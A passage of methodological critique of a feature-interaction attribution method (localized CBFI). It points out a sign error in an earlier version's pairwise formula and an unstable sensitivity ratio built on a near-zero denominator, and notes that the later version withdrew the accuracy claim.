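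The earlier version's formula for pairs also has the wrong sign. It equals minus the mixed difference, so an AND rule on two features gets −1 instead of +1, although the text describes positive values as synergy. Testing different implementations on a simple AND rule before averaging their scores would catch a reversed sign, which would otherwise make identical findings cancel.

The earlier version also reported that localized CBFI was 1,952.7 times as sensitive to interacting features as to additive ones, compared with 41.9 times for Shapley interaction values. The first ratio comes from one synthetic function and divides an average score of 1.1716 by one of 0.0006. Because the denominator is so close to zero, a tiny change in the noise would greatly change the ratio. In the later version, Oh no longer claims that localized CBFI detects interactions more accurately than the dedicated indices.
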